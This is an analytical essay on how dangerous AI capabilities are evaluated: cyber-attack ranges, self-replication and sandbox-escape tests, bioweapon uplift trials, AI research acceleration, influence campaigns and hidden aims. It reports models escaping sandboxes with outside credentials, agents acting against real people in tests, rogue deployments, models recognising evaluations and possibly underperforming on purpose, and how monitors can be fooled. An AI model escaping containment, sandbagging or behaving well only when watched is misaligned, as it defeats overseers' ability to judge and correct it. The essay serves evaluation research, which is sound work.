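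The test was easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and nobody was watching for intruders. The models' safeguards against helping with attacks were also off.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of the models, which might do better with more computing power or a better harness, but it doesn't settle how they would do against real companies' networks. These may be harder to attack because security staff can respond, or easier because they contain forgotten, outdated machines.

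Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, judged that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

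OpenAI had made a similar judgment three months earlier, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company's 2025 framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI can't test this by attacking many real systems, so it has to extrapolate from simulations and a limited number of permitted tests. AISI's result supports the decision, but it comes from a single simulated network, so it can't show what a model could do to many real networks.

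Individual security flaws are easier to check, because someone can confirm a flaw by exploiting it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that others had already published, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. That test leaves out flaws nobody knew about, but those can be counted once someone confirms them. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found.

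Cyber tests also need to get harder as models improve. AISI calculates time horizons for cyber tasks at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models, but the results understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

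Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and that in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access, which protected outsiders but also prevented the models from looking up information or downloading tools, so they might have done better with access.

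### Self-replication

A self-replicating AI system would copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control and keep running there. Evaluators can't let a system try this on the open internet, because they might not be able to stop it. Instead, they can split the job into parts, test each one in a closed environment, and use a program to check whether it worked. For example, a model might have to copy a file that stands in for its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rent a server from a pretend company, pay for it, install a copy, and restart the copy after a shutdown.

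The scores for the parts don't determine how likely a model is to complete the whole job. If a model passes each of five parts 80% of the time, and the results are independent, it passes all five 33% of the time with one attempt at each. With up to three attempts at each, its chance rises to 96%. Outside the test, a failed payment might have no consequences or might alert the server company, so someone has to judge how many attempts the model would get.

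METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a broader assessment, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such a deployment would fall short of spreading across the internet. METR based this conclusion on its judgment of several kinds of evidence, not on a test in which agents started such a deployment.

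Developers do test whether models can escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

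The 3.1% measures a mixture of ability and willingness, so it doesn't show that the newer, more capable model is worse at escaping. Anthropic may have made that model less willing to break rules. The model may also have recognised the test, since it more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. To measure ability alone, evaluators would have to tell the model to escape and give it good reasons to try hard.

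### Biological and chemical weapons

Researchers use harmless proxies to check whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons, since they can't let people make real ones. The most direct proxy is a laboratory experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI's help than without it.

In the one randomized trial of this kind, 153 novices attempted a series of biological laboratory tasks, some of them with access to AI models from mid-2025. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it. If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with AI and five without.

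This is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

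The result also depended on the users, as in the Kenyan trial of business advice. A novice who doesn't know what to ask may get little from a model that could help an experienced biologist a lot. Newer models may be better at detecting a novice's misunderstandings, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

Anthropic has to decide without such a trial which safeguards each new model needs. Under its policy, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons. The CB-2 threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to depend on whether a model could help moderately resourced teams that had expert support. It now depends on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout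 the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet, because a model could help a team greatly without being able to replace its best specialist.

*Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card (a developer's published report on a new model) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that the company thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic thought so because the model gave "specific, actionable information" that could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly says the company treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities. A developer can treat a model this way as a precaution, without proof that novices succeed more often.

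For CB-2, the same card relies heavily on comparison with an earlier model. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. This approach is sensible for a single comparison, but modest differences between successive models can add up to a large one, so evaluators also need a fixed standard.

Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 came closer to testing the whole job. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Teams worked with the model on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth metals, and experts graded their reports. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

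The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. If the graders were right, the model let participants do 15 days' work in two, but nobody observed how long the same work takes without it. Anthropic could measure this by randomly giving half the teams the model and the rest only ordinary software.

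The feasibility scores have a different weakness, which a control group would not remove. They depend on experts recognising that a design is feasible, even when it uses an idea they don't know. The small number of graders adds to the uncertainty. Only three experts gave feedback on how much the earlier Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons.

The blogger thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed its mind. This is a fair criticism. If a company announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would trigger stronger safeguards, outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rule, though the choice of 6 would still be a judgment.

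### Automating AI research

An AI system that speeds up AI research could make every other capability on this list arrive sooner. Some of its contributions are very easy to check. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to make a training program run faster, and its version was about 52 times as fast as the original. A grader can measure this exactly with a clock, without understanding how Claude did it.

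A faster program speeds up research only if researchers spend much of their time waiting for it. If a fifth of a project consists of running this program and the rest doesn't change, making the program 52 times faster reduces the total time to

0.8 + 0.2 / 52 ≈ 0.804

of what it was, so the project goes only about 24% faster. The result also depends on how inefficient the original program was.

Anthropic has tried to measure its research more broadly by estimating the share of the work that Claude "leads". The estimate for August 2026 was 26%, which a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* cites against the company. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the result depends on how they interpret "leads", and they may rate a similar model too highly. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would show whether the models are biased, but not how much the tasks mattered.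 Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and contribute much less than a quarter of the progress.

Surveying staff is no better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic's employees later estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence too, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

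METR's randomized trial of how much AI speeds up software developers had two problems. The *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February reports that some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half her tasks and makes no difference to the others. If she submits only the others, the trial will find no effect. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

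METR then tried to measure the pace of AI R&D across a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on an index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

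That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on other work. As with other test scores, a one-point gain may represent more improvement at some levels of the index than at others.

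In September, Anthropic had written in the card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's 1.9 doesn't clearly contradict this. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although it considers that share very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times what it had been. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the upper end. METR also had data on newer, unreleased models.

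People who have read the same numbers disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds for automated R&D. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, a decision thezvi strongly disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a middle position on the models Anthropic had in July. METR considered the risk of catastrophe from them low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

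Outsiders can't resolve the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment even where the underlying data are numbers. Choosing which research to pursue is even harder to measure, and it is a large part of what automation would have to take over.

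### Strategy, institutions and hidden aims

Evaluators can't directly test whether an AI system could outmanoeuvre a government over ten years. The test would take too long, and a system that succeeded would have gained the power the test was meant to keep from it. Evaluators have to use simulated businesses, war games and short-term forecasts instead, which leave out much of what makes real strategy difficult. A poor result is also hard to interpret, because a capable system might perform badly on purpose to look harmless.

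Manipulating an institution, such as a ministry or a newspaper, raises the same problem. Anthropic tests whether its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. In September, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can use the scores to compare models, but they depend on how the test's designers think people respond to such campaigns.

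In persuasion experiments with real people, AI systems have changed participants' opinions more than expert humans did. But it is hard to predict from these results whether a system could sway an institution. A system that persuades one official to favour a contract may still fail because her lawyers, the finance ministry and a rival bidder all object. If one person can sign the contract alone, though, the system may need to persuade only that person.

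Investigators can also study past influence campaigns. This provides real outcomes, but only for the campaigns they discover, and they are least likely to discover the most skilful ones. As with cheating on software tests, a lower count of discovered campaigns could mean that there were fewer campaigns or that they were better concealed.

Hidden aims are different because an aim isn't an ability. Evaluators can fairly easily test how well a model hides something, since they can tell it what to hide. METR gave agents a second task alongside their main one and had another model monitor them for signs of it. METR knew which agents had a second task, so it could check each of the monitor's verdicts. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. The experiment measures how well an agent can hide an assigned task, but not whether it has an aim of its own.

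Researchers can't safely deploy a system to find out whether it would cause harm, so they give it simulated opportunities to do so. But METR reports that AI systems typically detect that they are being tested and behave better when they do. Small clues may be enough to reveal a test. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the tested model what the researchers are looking for.

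Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a hidden aim. A model with a hidden aim recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves perfectly, but otherwise reveals the aim and fails. A model without one always passes. After a pass, the chance of a hidden aim falls only from 1% to about 0.9%. If the model could recognise the test 10% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. METR is considering more realistic simulations and ways to look inside a model for signs that it is thinking about being tested.

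Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect all their behaviour. For the second claim, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and tests of the models themselves. The report also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or be more aware of evaluations, than Anthropic believes.

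Good behaviour is more convincing in a model that is bad at hiding things. But a model that is good at hiding things might deliberately do badly on tests of that ability. Evaluators can reduce this risk by rewarding the model for hiding things well in the tests, or by looking for sudden drops in performance compared with similar models. More tests can't completely rule it out if the model might recognise them as tests.

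### Are the gravest capabilities the hardest to check?

The table lists the capabilities roughly from the most to the least checkable.

| Capability | What evaluators can check by outcome | Recent result | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Whether a model takes over a simulated network | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on a hardened network | Whether it would succeed against many real networks with people defending them |
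| Automating AI research | The speed of a program; benchmark scores over time | A program 52 times faster; models improving about 1.9 times as fast | How much of the acceleration is due to AI, and whether it extends to less measurable work |
| Self-replication | Each part of the job, in a closed environment | Agents at four companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment | Whether a model could combine the parts and survive attempts to stop it |
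| Known biological or chemical weapons (CB-1) | Whether novices complete harmless laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, using 2025 models; Anthropic treats its newest models as having reached CB-1 | Whether help with those tasks would carry over to a weapon |
| New biological or chemical weapons (CB-2) | Very little of the whole job | No report written with Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Whether a new design would work, and whether experts would recognise it |
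| Manipulating institutions | Changes in individuals' opinions and actions | Opus 5.5 slightly behind Mythos 5.1 in a simulated campaign | How a real institution would respond |
| Long-range strategy | Results in simulations; short-term forecasts | No direct result | Whether skill in a simulation carries over to years of real conflict |
| Hidden aims | Whether a model can hide a task that evaluators gave it | Mythos 5.2 suspects tests more often than other recent Claude models | Whether the model has aims of its own that it hides |

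The ranking only loosely fits the claim that the most dangerous capabilities are the hardest to check. Hidden aims and long-range strategy are the hardest to check, and many researchers consider a system with both the gravest danger. But cyber-attacks on hospitals or power stations are among the easiest to check, and they could also be catastrophic. Automated AI research is also near the top, although it might lead to all the others. Ratings of danger also depend partly on expert judgment, so a different panel could rate the capabilities differently and find a stronger or weaker pattern.

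Evaluators can check a dangerous act by outcome when it has a harmless version that is about equally difficult. Breaking into a simulated network requires many of the same skills as breaking into a real one, because both can run the same software. Growing a harmless virus requires only some of the skills needed to make a weapon. No harmless task comes close to gaining lasting control over a government. Grave acts often lack a harmless version because they involve many people and can't be undone, but cyber-attacks can be grave and still have one. Many harmless abilities, such as giving good career advice, are also hard to check.

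The asymmetry between success and failure makes the lower half of the table more worrying. A developer that says a model can't replace the best weapons specialists is relying on poor results in an exercise. Manheim's concern that graders may miss superhuman work applies here. There is no sign that this happened with Mythos 5.2, whose mistakes the experts could describe in detail. But if a later model stopped making those mistakes, the experts would learn less from its grades.

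More funding would close some of these gaps. A larger trial with current models would show much more precisely how much AI helps novices, and adding a control group to the experts' exercise would do the same for experts. Independent reviewers could check METR's estimate if Anthropic let them see the redacted evidence. Hidden aims are harder to check, because no amount of funding would make it safe to give a system a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does.
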